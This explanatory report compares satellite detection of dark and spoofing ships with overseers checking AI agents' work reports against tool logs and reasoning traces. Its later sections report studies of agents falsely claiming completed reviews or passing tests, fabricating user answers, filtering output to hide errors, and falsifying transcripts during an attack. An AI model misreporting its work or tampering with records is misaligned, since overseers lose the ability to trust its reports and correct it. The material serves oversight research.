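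These ranges depend on sorting the detections into fishing and other vessels, which radar can't do directly. A neural network sorted them using each ship's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance to port, and was right about 90% of the time in tests. But researchers trained it on ships that broadcast, because only those had known identities, and then used it on ships that didn't. The published ranges come from recalibrating the network with fishing vessels as one-third and then two-thirds of the test sample. They don't cover every way the network could be wrong. Paolo and colleagues expect some errors where hardly any ships broadcast, as in Southeast Asia.

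The two records differ enough to change where the world's fishing appears to take place. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar are in Asia.

Most of these ships were probably not deceiving anyone. Paolo and colleagues call them "not publicly tracked", and many had no duty to broadcast. The IMO's rule largely exempts fishing vessels, and national rules vary. Kroodsma and colleagues knew of no AIS requirement for Chinese or Seychelles fishing vessels, and Taiwan introduced one only in January 2022. Some of the ships may have been sending their positions privately to a government through VMS. Most of the unmatched transport and energy vessels were in Asian waters with poor satellite reception, so many may have been broadcasting signals that no one received. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing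 markets*, a 2026 review, accepts that a missing signal doesn't by itself imply illegal fishing. But it says the result may mean that illegal fishing is much more common than earlier estimates suggested, at least in regions such as West Africa and Southeast Asia. That may be right, but the radar data can't distinguish illegal boats from exempt ones.

Before treating an unmatched spot as suspicious, an investigator needs to know that the ship had to broadcast. For cargo ships this depends on gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, which satellite images don't show. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a ship's length, width and type from a radar image, then looks up the tonnage of similar ships. On a small test set, the average error in tonnage was about 14% with the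 ship's true dimensions and 58% with the system's own estimates. With errors that large, a ship estimated at 400 tons could well be under the 300-ton limit.

Global Fishing Watch has since added daylight photographs from another pair of European satellites, Sentinel-2. These resolve objects about 10 metres across, and Global Fishing Watch (2025) reports about three times as many vessels as in its radar mapping, with coverage up to the shoreline. The software can also estimate a boat's speed and direction, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Expanded Vessel Detections with Sentinel-2 Optical Imagery*. However, cloud and darkness block the view. Many of the added boats are also small, and small boats seldom have to carry AIS, so the number of suspicious vessels need not rise in proportion to the number detected.

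Global Fishing Watch is using images from Planet, a commercial satellite company, to detect even smaller boats. Its *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus* puts the smallest detectable boats at about five metres. Coastal waters now get a new image every one to three weeks, according to the organisation's *A Research Roadmap*. That is frequent enough to map where small boats fish, but not to check one boat's track from day to day.

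### Four sensors off North Korea

One kind of sensor may miss a fleet almost completely. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combined four data sources to study waters where United Nations sanctions had restricted foreign fishing since September 2017 and where most of the boats did not broadcast their positions.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
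|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity and detailed movements | Vessels that don't broadcast |
| Satellite radar | Large metal ships, even under cloud | Small wooden boats; days without an image |
| Night-light sensor | Boats with bright lamps, every night | Unlit boats; anything under cloud |
| High-resolution photographs | The type of vessel and what it is doing | Anything under cloud; areas and days without an image |

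The largest group was pair trawlers, which are easy to recognise from above because they work in twos with one net between them. The researchers trained a neural network to find the pairs in 22 days of satellite images, then ordered sharper images of the same places to confirm its detections. They counted at least 796 of these trawlers in 2017 and 588 in 2018.

Other boats fish for squid at night with lamps that attract them. The Chinese boats carry up to 700 bulbs and are by far the brightest in the region, so the night-light sensor could tell them apart. There were at least 108 of these Chinese boats in 2017 and 130 in 2018. The same sensor picked up much dimmer North Korean boats, which are wooden, 10 to 20 metres long, and carry five to 20 bulbs. About 3,000 of them fished in Russian waters in 2018, although Russia had authorised fewer than 100 since 2014.

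On 24 October 2017, a radar satellite and the night-light sensor passed over the area within two hours of each other. The Chinese pair trawlers appeared only on radar, and the North Korean boats appeared only as lights. An observer with only one of these records would have missed a whole fleet and could not have told from that record that any boats were missing.

Neither sensor could show where the large fleet of trawlers came from, so Park and colleagues relied on the few that broadcast their positions. Their AIS tracks led back to Chinese ports, and the researchers matched 140 of them to vessels in the photographs. Inspections by the South Korean authorities also pointed to China.

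The researchers also compared their estimate with counts by the South Korean coast guard, which had recorded Chinese ships crossing into and out of North Korean waters. The satellite estimate of days spent fishing was 70% of the figure implied by those counts for 2017 and 91% for 2018. Agreement this close between two quite different methods makes a gross error in either unlikely. Some shortfall is also expected, since cloud and missing images cause undercounting. Cloud blocks both the photographs and the night-light sensor, so the four sources do not give four independent chances of detection.

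The conclusion that the fishing was illegal came from law, not from satellites. If the ships lacked permission from China and North Korea, they were fishing illegally, and if either government had approved the fishing, that government was violating the sanctions.

### Four tankers in the Black Sea

To catch false positions, analysts start from a broadcast and look for the ship, which is a different search from the one used to count silent ships. SkyTruth, a non-profit group that studies satellite images, does this with Global Fishing Watch. Their software looks for ships more than 80 metres long that radar repeatedly fails to detect at the positions they broadcast.

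SkyTruth (2023) describes four tankers that were flagged as suspicious in 2023, the *Ginza*, *Tivy Gold*, *Katsuyama* and *Loura B*, each about 180 metres long. Between January and May they broadcast positions off Bulgaria and Romania, in some cases for weeks. Three separate lines of evidence showed that these positions were false.

The ships were missing from the radar images. Eleven Sentinel-1 images taken in two periods between 18 February and 1 April covered the *Tivy Gold*'s reported position, but the ship did not appear in any of them. Radar detected it normally before, between and after those periods.

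The ships' signals also reached antennas far from their reported positions. A crew that falsifies its coordinates can't choose which antennas pick up the signal, and 99% of the messages that shore antennas receive come from within 50 nautical miles. An antenna at the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and Russia, received signals from the *Ginza* and the *Tivy Gold* while both reported being 400 miles to the south-west. Another, in the Russian port of Novorossiysk, picked up the *Loura B* while it reported a position about as far away. This exposed the false positions and let the analysts narrow down the true ones to a few docks and anchorages near each antenna.

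Finally, the tracks didn't look like the movements of real ships. They contained identical stretches repeated several times and almost instant jumps over long distances. A ship at anchor drifts with the wind and current, which scatters its positions, but these tracks lacked that scatter. The *Loura B*'s positions at anchor all fell inside a small rectangle. This check uses only the broadcasts, so running it on every ship takes little effort. It is probably also the easiest check to defeat, since better software could add some drift.

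SkyTruth had more complete evidence for some of the four ships than for others. For the *Katsuyama*, it had only the radar and the track. It never found an antenna that had picked up the ship during its false broadcasts, perhaps because the one at Kerch stopped working in late March. For the *Ginza*, it also had high-resolution photographs from 9 to 11 February, which showed a very similar ship at the Russian port of Taman that was not broadcasting.

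SkyTruth says it can't be sure why the operators of the four ships falsified their positions. The analysts first assumed that the *Ginza* had gone to Taman for oil products, which were under Western price caps, but then saw on a map of the port that the ship's berth handled sunflower-seed oil. The *Katsuyama* later loaded at the same berth, this time broadcasting its true position, and port records in India confirm that it delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower-seed oil. Russian occupiers were allegedly exporting seized Ukrainian crops by this route, but nobody confirmed what the *Ginza* had carried.

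### How much repeated absence proves

Suppose that radar misses an honestly reporting ship of this size in 5% of images, a cautious figure given the detection rate that Paolo and colleagues found. One absence is then weak evidence that a ship is misreporting its position. If the misses are independent, the chance of *n* in a row is 0.05ⁿ, which for eleven images is about 5 in 10¹⁵. Even with a miss rate of 9%, about what Kroodsma and colleagues found for large ships in their coarser images, the chance is only around 3 in a trillion.

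Repeated checks also protect against false alarms when software watches thousands of ships. At a 5% miss rate, about one honest ship in 8,000 would be missing from three images in a row by chance, so a search through a large fleet would find a few. It would almost never find an honest ship missing from eleven in a row.

But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each miss has its own cause, such as rough water on one day and a bad angle on another. A single lasting cause could hide a ship every time. The filter for oil platforms might be removing an anchored ship from every image. The ship might be in a crowded anchorage, always close to other hulls. Or a small boat might be using a tanker's identity number, so the software searches for a much larger object than the one that is there.

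The table shows what happens if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of some such cause. That figure is only an illustration.

| Images in a row without the ship | Chance for an honest ship if all misses are independent | Chance if one honest ship in 1,000 has a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 890 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
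| 11 | 1 in 205 trillion | about 1 in 1,000 |

After about three radar images that don't show a ship at its reported position, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether a lasting cause is making radar miss it, so more radar images add almost nothing. An analyst who has eleven such images and wants to be surer should look for a reason radar might keep failing, and for evidence that the same problem wouldn't affect.

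SkyTruth had both for the *Tivy Gold*. Radar found the ship normally whenever its track was true, so the hull was visible to radar and the recorded length was not badly wrong. Radar could still have missed the ship because of something at the claimed location, such as a crowded anchorage. That would not affect the antenna at Kerch, because its reception doesn't depend on radar. The case against the *Tivy Gold* is therefore very strong, although the figure of 5 in 10¹⁵ exaggerates how much of that strength comes from the images.

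An earlier investigation also compared a ship's reported position with a radar image. In 2020, AIS data showed the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a US Navy survey ship 100 metres long, on its way into the Baltic. The radar image of its reported position didn't show the ship, but clearly showed two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long. An image that shows a 27-metre boat should also show a ship nearly four times as long, so this single absence is much stronger evidence that the ship wasn't there than the average miss rate would suggest.

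The navy case also shows that an empty patch of sea or a distant receiving antenna can prove a position false without showing who falsified it. Global Fishing Watch found the same pattern of false data in the tracks of nearly a hundred naval vessels and confirmed 15 of the cases against satellite images. Some tracks had the same mismatch between position and antenna as the tankers' signals. For example, an antenna in Gdynia, Poland, had supposedly received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. The crews appear not to have sent these positions at all. Somebody had simulated the tracks, and nobody has identified how they got into the data.

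The tankers' tracks help to show whether the false positions came from the ships or from an outsider. On 25 March, the *Tivy Gold*'s reported position jumped from a false track off Bulgaria to the dock at Taman, where the ship really was. Two days later, as the ship left the dock, its reported position jumped straight back to the false track. If an outsider had been inventing that track, the ship's own signals should have continued alongside it. The switching suggests that one transmitter, aboard the ship, sent both the true and the false positions.

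### The tanker *Skipper*

In December 2025, US forces seized the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker, near Venezuela after it had broadcast a position off Guyana. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* concludes that the ship's operators probably falsified its position twice that year, from 5 to 9 July in the Persian Gulf and from 27 October to 8 December off the north coast of South America. SkyTruth attributes a separate half-hour of false positions on 5 July to outside GPS interference.

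The tanker's track first drew attention in July because its movements were unrealistic. A single radar image, taken early on 6 July, showed no ship at the broadcast position. A ship of 333 metres should have been obvious, although one image would be weak evidence for a ship near the limit of what radar can detect. The image couldn't show where the tanker had gone, but TankerTrackers.com, a company that follows oil shipments, spotted it at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July. Sentinel-1 images are too coarse to identify a ship, but according to Scientific American, the company recognises individual tankers with the help of a visual search engine built from pictures of thousands of them.

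A ship's reported positions can also be checked against records on land. According to Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela*, analysts at the trade-data company Kpler told the BBC that the *Skipper* had repeatedly broadcast positions at Iraq's Basrah oil terminal. The terminal's own logs had no record of the ship. A terminal has its own reasons to record which ships load there, so a ship's absence from those logs is stronger evidence that it wasn't there than its absence from a public tracking map.

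The evidence for the autumn period was much fuller. SkyTruth used several optical images to confirm that the ship was not at the position it was broadcasting off Guyana. ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025) verified more than a dozen images, dated from 30 October to 4 December, that showed it off Barcelona, Venezuela, about 550 miles from its broadcast position. Images from 14 November appear to show it loading crude at Venezuela's José terminal, and it was there again on 18 November.

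The accounts disagree about what the transmitter was doing in the meantime. A Kpler analyst told ABC News that the tanker loaded 1.1 million barrels with its transponder switched off, and Inside GNSS reports that it disappeared from public tracking feeds on 7 November and did not return until 10 December. SkyTruth, however, reports that it was broadcasting a position in Guyana's waters on 18 November. The companies may have had access to different receivers, or the crew may have alternated between false positions and silence. In either case, the photographs show the ship at the terminal.

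## Checking AI agents' work reports against their tool logs

An AI agent's work report and its tool log describe the same job, so an overseer can compare them, much as analysts compare a ship's broadcast with a radar image. A log usually contains far more information than a radar image, so the harder part is often interpreting the report, where one paragraph of ordinary prose may make a dozen claims, some of them vague.

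### From a claim to a log entry

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, describes a procedure for a language model judge. The judge first collects every statement about what the agent did, what now works or what it verified, skipping plans, questions and honest hedges. For each statement, it searches the session log for the evidence the agent had, such as a command's output, an error message or the absence of any relevant command. It then decides whether that evidence supports the statement. A hedge excuses a claim only if it names the specific gap, so "Let me know if you hit issues" is not enough when the tests never ran.

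The overseer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. For example, if the agent that repaired the invoicing program reports that all tests pass, the overseer looks for the last command that could have run the tests, and for any edits after it.

| What the log shows | Label for "all tests pass" |
|---|---|
| The full set of tests ran after the last edit, and all passed | Supported |
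| The last test run ended with three failures | Contradicted |
| The agent only searched and edited files, so nothing it did could have started the tests | Contradicted, as a report of work done |
| The tests passed, but the agent then edited the program again | Unresolved for the finished program |
| The agent ran a script that may start the tests, but the log has none of its output | Unresolved |

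If no test ran, the overseer can still run the tests. If they all pass, the agent was right about the program but still falsely reported running them. That matters because an agent that reports tests it never ran will eventually do so when the program is broken.

An edit made after the last test is easy to miss, because the log still contains a successful run. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both trial cases, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run.

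An accurate report is often easy to recognise. In one of the 8,600 sessions, the agent wrote that all 256 tests had passed and that it had left out eight others. The output of its last command showed the same numbers.

Studies differ most over claims that go further than the log without conflicting with it. The judge in the study of 8,600 sessions counts a claim of verification as overselling if the log has no verifying action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it identifiably goes beyond what the evidence establishes, but a missing test alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues count a report only if the records contradict it. These three definitions would give different rates for the same set of reports.

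### Reviews that skip files

An agent's claim to have opened a file is one of the easiest to check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests such claims with five tasks: a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, a release check of 221 files, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to lie and asked it to state how it had scoped its review.

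Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software and could take in all of a task's files at once. The four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

A file counts as touched if the output of the agent's commands included at least one line that appears in no other file. This rule is lenient, since a search that returns a single such line is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). For each of these runs, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of reporting misleading. Together,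 they occurred in 80.4% of incomplete runs and 55% of all runs.

In the paper's most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material were about as likely to claim they had read it all as agents that had read nearly all of it.

The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models finished more reviews, but within the Claude and GPT families they were no more likely to disclose a gap when they left one. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but did not disclose the gap in 65.9%. Checking only for false statements would have ranked it as the most honest. These comparisons also reflect the software around each proprietary model.

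Undisclosed gaps are hard to catch by checking each claim separately, because every claim may be true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the parts it had inspected. It had compiled them all but had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. A reader would probably assume it had read all 221, and only a comparison with the full list of files exposes the gap.

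OverclaimBench may understate false claims about reading, because an agent can touch a file without reading most of it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and the test never counts those as overclaims. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing only 57% of their lines.

On the other hand, the tasks are harder than much everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made them large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. The judge seems to be a smaller worry. It labelled each incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

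### What the missing files cost

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Most of this difference probably comes from the skipped reading, not the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time when it had not.

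Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8% of the defects. This is partly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Admitting a gap is therefore no sign of a good review, but it lets the user know that someone needs to check the work again. An agent that claims to have read everything gives the user a reason to skip that check.

Users can reduce skipped files by having the agent delegate to subagents, which are additional model sessions that each do part of the job and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that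 were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 with subagents, so a user who insists on subagents will get fewer of them. But when a review is incomplete, the user is less likely to be told. This is partly because the mix of models changed. GPT-5.6-terra, which almost never admitted a gap, produced a third of the incomplete reviews with subagents and about a fifth without. The mix can't explain all of the rise, because the share of incomplete reviews that didn't admit the gap also rose within single models, from 60.8% to 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 64.9% to 100% for Claude Fable 5. For the three GPT models, that share was above 90% with or without subagents.

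### False claims in ordinary work

Yang and colleagues studied 435 work reports from everyday use, taken from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. One researcher compared each report with the record of the session up to that point, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

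To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they studied a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these into eleven subtypes in four groups. The groups' shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one group.

| Group | Share of claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Completeness; behaviour under particular conditions; an intermediate result taken as proof that something works |
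| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Quantities; actions taken; outcomes of checks |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect rules |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version |

Somebody noticed each of these errors, so the shares may not hold for errors that nobody caught. A user soon notices that a feature doesn't work, but may never notice a wrong count. In one session, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the total was now 14. The user caught the mistake only because the jump seemed odd. Once a user had raised a problem, dealing with it took a median of three further user messages and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time.

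In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. About 3,640 of these episodes (22.58%) involved an agent misreporting its own work. At most 18% of sessions had such an episode, and probably fewer, because one session can contain several. Because the method relies on developers' objections, it misses false reports that developers believed or silently worked around.

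Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer over the same period, so the growing share doesn't mean agents misreported more often. The trend is not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool they studied, so a shift from one type to the other may explain some of it.

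Wang and colleagues asked AI models to build or improve other AI agents, then compared the models' final reports with the records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports when the models built an agent from scratch, and 3 of 19 when they tuned an existing agent towards a measurable target. In all nine cases, the model had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which a model admitted partial success or failure. The samples are small, but an overseer with little time should probably start with the reports of full success.

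Some of the agents that the builders delivered also misreported their work. In a third group of tasks, builders added features to existing products, and 33 attempts produced something that could run. In 13 of those, the resulting agent reported at least one outcome that its logs or the state of the system contradicted. For example, one agent said it had applied a change exactly once, but the records showed that it never had.

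The results of these studies look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counted.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading report, in demanding tests | 80.4% of 774 |
| Yang and colleagues | Real work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% of 435 |
| Wang and colleagues | Builders' reports claiming completion that the records contradicted | 9 of 40 |
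| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback that involved misreporting | 22.58% of 16,118 |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The last figure is so low because a case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The 37.24% includes slips that would make little difference. The figures also overlap, since three of the five studies draw wholly or partly on SWE-chat, whose developers are early adopters working in public. In everyday coding, minor false claims seem to be common, and severe ones seem to be rare but not negligible.

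### Automating the comparison

Few users have time to read a log of several hundred entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links each claim in an agent's report to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence.

Yang and colleagues went further and automated the judgment. Their tool, FaithDetector, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report, the record of the session up to that point and guidance based on the four groups of error. The model splits the report into claims, compares each with the record and quotes its evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

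They tested FaithDetector and the baseline, a model given only a general request, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), while the baseline caught 59.7%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged as unfaithful, 90.9% were unfaithful (its precision), compared with 78.8% for the baseline. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guidance and how much from the rest of the procedure.

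FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the main measure, and the baseline scored 80.42%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. Faithful claims are easier to recognise here, which raises the average. FaithDetector's F1 on unfaithful claims alone was 88.9%.

A larger share of FaithDetector's alarms would be wrong where unfaithful claims are rarer, as with alarms about gaps in AIS. The published scores imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, and FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in 20 were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of its alarms would be wrong.

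The test also left out claims that the researchers could not resolve, which are presumably the hardest. Some disagreements between FaithDetector and the researchers are about how strict to be. One agent reported that installing software packages had created a certain file, as the install command normally does. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because no later command confirmed that the file was there.

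An organisation that uses a model for this work should first test it on its own logs, because the model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check claims was often too lenient.

### What the log cannot settle

Even when a report matches the log, the logged results may not establish what the report claims. Yang and colleagues found many errors of this kind. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these steps, but it had uploaded the work somewhere other than where the user needed it. Another agent reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check was of an older version without the fix.

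In both of these cases, a reader who knew what the user had asked for and which version each result described could have found the error in the records. Sometimes the records are not enough. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, the plugin hung. Only a test in the real program could have settled the claim, and the agent had not run one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

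The log also can't show whether an agent examined what it opened. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had received the whole proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text, although they don't regard this as established.

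That case looks more like a mistake than a lie, but a log rarely proves either. The study of 8,600 sessions distinguishes error from fabrication. An agent that misreads a test summary makes an error, because it bases its claim on real output. In another session, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank replies. Each time, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user that nothing in the log could have suggested, and it saved them all as the user's decisions.

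A fabricated answer is worse than a misread one, and a reviewer can usually tell them apart by checking the log. But fabrication doesn't show that the agent was trying to mislead anyone. In that session, the agent also wrote in its reasoning that the user had made these choices, so it may have filled in what usually comes next.

### When the log is independent

All of these checks depend on a log that the agent can't tamper with, and not every system has one. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used agents that run on people's own computers. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text. A log on the same computer would have little protection from an agent that got past those controls. It is much safer to send each entry immediately to a separate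 machine, where the agent can't edit or delete it.

Another approach is to seal the record cryptographically so that anyone can detect a later change. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that captures and seals a record of an agent's calls to models and tools, its changes to files and its network activity. The seal doesn't prevent tampering. It also can't help if the record was wrong from the start, so users still have to trust the software that captures the events.

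Agents have already interfered with records at that earlier stage. Redwood Research reports that in an incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, agents made one command appear in their transcripts while a different one ran. The investigators found falsification of this kind, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

An agent can also weaken the evidence without altering the log, because it chooses which commands to run. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but filtered out everything except the summary line. It then reported "All clean". A later run showed that the same summary line can appear alongside errors. The log was accurate, but the agent's command had removed any error messages from the output. If an agent writes a test script that prints "pass" whatever happens, the log will also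 show "pass". So a test result is independent evidence only if the agent had no part in the test, or if somebody has inspected what the agent wrote.

Subagents' summaries create a similar problem. They appear in the main agent's log as tool results, just like the output of a test, but they are also work reports and may contain overclaims of their own. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

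The main agent can also overstate a subagent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe an attempt to repair an audio program in which a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The main agent reported as fact that the component carried no audio, though nothing in the records had isolated it as the cause of the fault. An overseer who found the subagent's summary in the log might have accepted it as support for the main agent's claim.

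The remedy is to keep each subagent's tool log and trace the claim back to a command and its output. OverclaimBench, for example, counts a file as touched only if the file's contents appeared in the tool output of the main agent or a subagent, whatever either reported.

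## Watching signals and reasoning the agent needs for its own work

A crew can switch off AIS and lose fairly little, because the broadcast mainly serves other people, but without navigation radar it has trouble seeing other ships at night or in fog. So a ship hiding its position from the authorities will often keep its radar on, and anyone close enough with the right receiver can detect the pulses.

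This suggests that someone loses more by suppressing or faking a signal they need for their own work than by doing the same to a report they write for an overseer. The same may be true of AI agents. An agent's closest equivalent to a ship's radar is probably its reasoning trace, because models write these notes to get better answers. The trace could also help explain why the agent did what it did, which a tool log can't settle.

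### Listening for a ship's radar

A ship's navigation radar sends out pulses, so a receiver can find the ship without transmitting a signal as a radar satellite does. Weimerskirch, Filippi and colleagues (2017), in *Use of radar detectors to track attendance of albatrosses at fishing vessels*, put small receivers on seabirds to measure how often the birds meet fishing boats. *Radar detectors carried by Cape gannets reveal surprisingly few fishing vessel encounters* describes a similar 45-gram device that listens at 9.41 GHz, a marine radar frequency. In earlier tests on albatrosses, these devices had detected every vessel within 5 km of the birds.

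Weimerskirch, Collet and colleagues (2020), in *Ocean sentinel albatrosses locate illegal vessels*, used the method for surveillance. They fitted loggers to 169 albatrosses from Crozet, Kerguelen and Amsterdam, French islands in the southern Indian Ocean. Albatrosses can notice a boat from up to 30 km away and often fly over to it. The loggers on breeding adults checked for radar signals for one minute in every five and sent any detection by satellite immediately. A control centre on Réunion compared the detections with AIS and, in the islands' waters, with VMS, so that it could alert any navy ship in the area.

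Between December 2018 and June 2019, the loggers recorded 5,108 radar detections, which the researchers grouped into encounters with 353 vessels. In international waters, more than a third of the vessels had no AIS operating. The share was lower on average in national waters but varied from one country's zone to another.

The paper calls this the first estimate of undeclared fishing, which seems too strong. Some of these vessels may have been exempt from AIS, or receivers may have missed their signals, as with unmatched spots on satellite radar images. The birds choose where to fly and prefer fishing boats, so the 353 vessels are not a random sample of ships in the region. A boat that had switched off both its radar and its AIS would not appear in the data.

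### Radio detection from orbit

Satellites can do the same job over much larger areas. Companies such as UnseenLabs and HawkEye 360 sell the positions of ships' radio emissions, which their satellites can detect at night and through cloud. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) reports that UnseenLabs' satellites return about every three hours and locate a transmitter to within roughly a kilometre in good conditions. Features of the signal can help link one detection to another, but they don't reveal which ship sent it. One ship may also produce several detections, because it carries several transmitters.

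Analysts therefore have to pair each detection with an AIS track, much as they do with bright spots on a radar image. Grimm and colleagues compared ways of doing this. The companies don't publish their data, so the researchers simulated detections from the tracks of cargo ships off the United States. They took positions three to four hours apart and shifted each one by about a kilometre on average.

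They had designed a statistical model, adapted from a method for aligning biological sequences, that scores a detection against a ship's whole track. A much simpler rule, which picks the ship closest in distance and time, did better. When there were several candidates, the rule chose the right ship 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the best version of the model. The rule was also better at identifying detections that belonged to none of the broadcasting ships.

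Matching detections to ships would probably be harder in real waters. The researchers removed tracks with implausible speeds, split tracks at long gaps, and started every simulated detection from a ship that was broadcasting. Even so, the rule paired about one detection in ten with the wrong ship. In practice, such a mistake could match a silent ship's radar pulse to a nearby ship that was broadcasting, which would make the silent ship look accounted for.

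The principle also depends on how much a crew needs its radar. In clear weather on an empty sea, a crew can keep watch by eye and leave the radar off for a while. Radio detection therefore works best when sailing without radar is dangerous, and even then it shows only that a ship is there.

### Why a model may need to write its reasoning down

A language model produces each fragment of text by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all advanced models, later layers can't send their results back to earlier ones. But the model can write down an intermediate result, which becomes input to the first layer when the model produces the next fragment. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a calculation needs more successive steps than its layers can handle. People similarly multiply two six-digit numbers on paper because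 they can't hold all the steps in their heads.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, built a case for monitoring on this fact. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most severe kinds of misconduct, such as planned sabotage that avoids detection, require long reasoning.
2. Long reasoning has to pass through the written trace.
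3. People, or other models acting as monitors, can read the trace.
4. A monitor can therefore see at least some of the reasoning behind such misconduct, perhaps in time to stop it.

The simplest way of training reasoning models also helps, because it rewards only the final answer. This doesn't directly push the model to make its trace look good, as it may with a work report, though other kinds of training can put pressure on the trace. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces before misbehaving.

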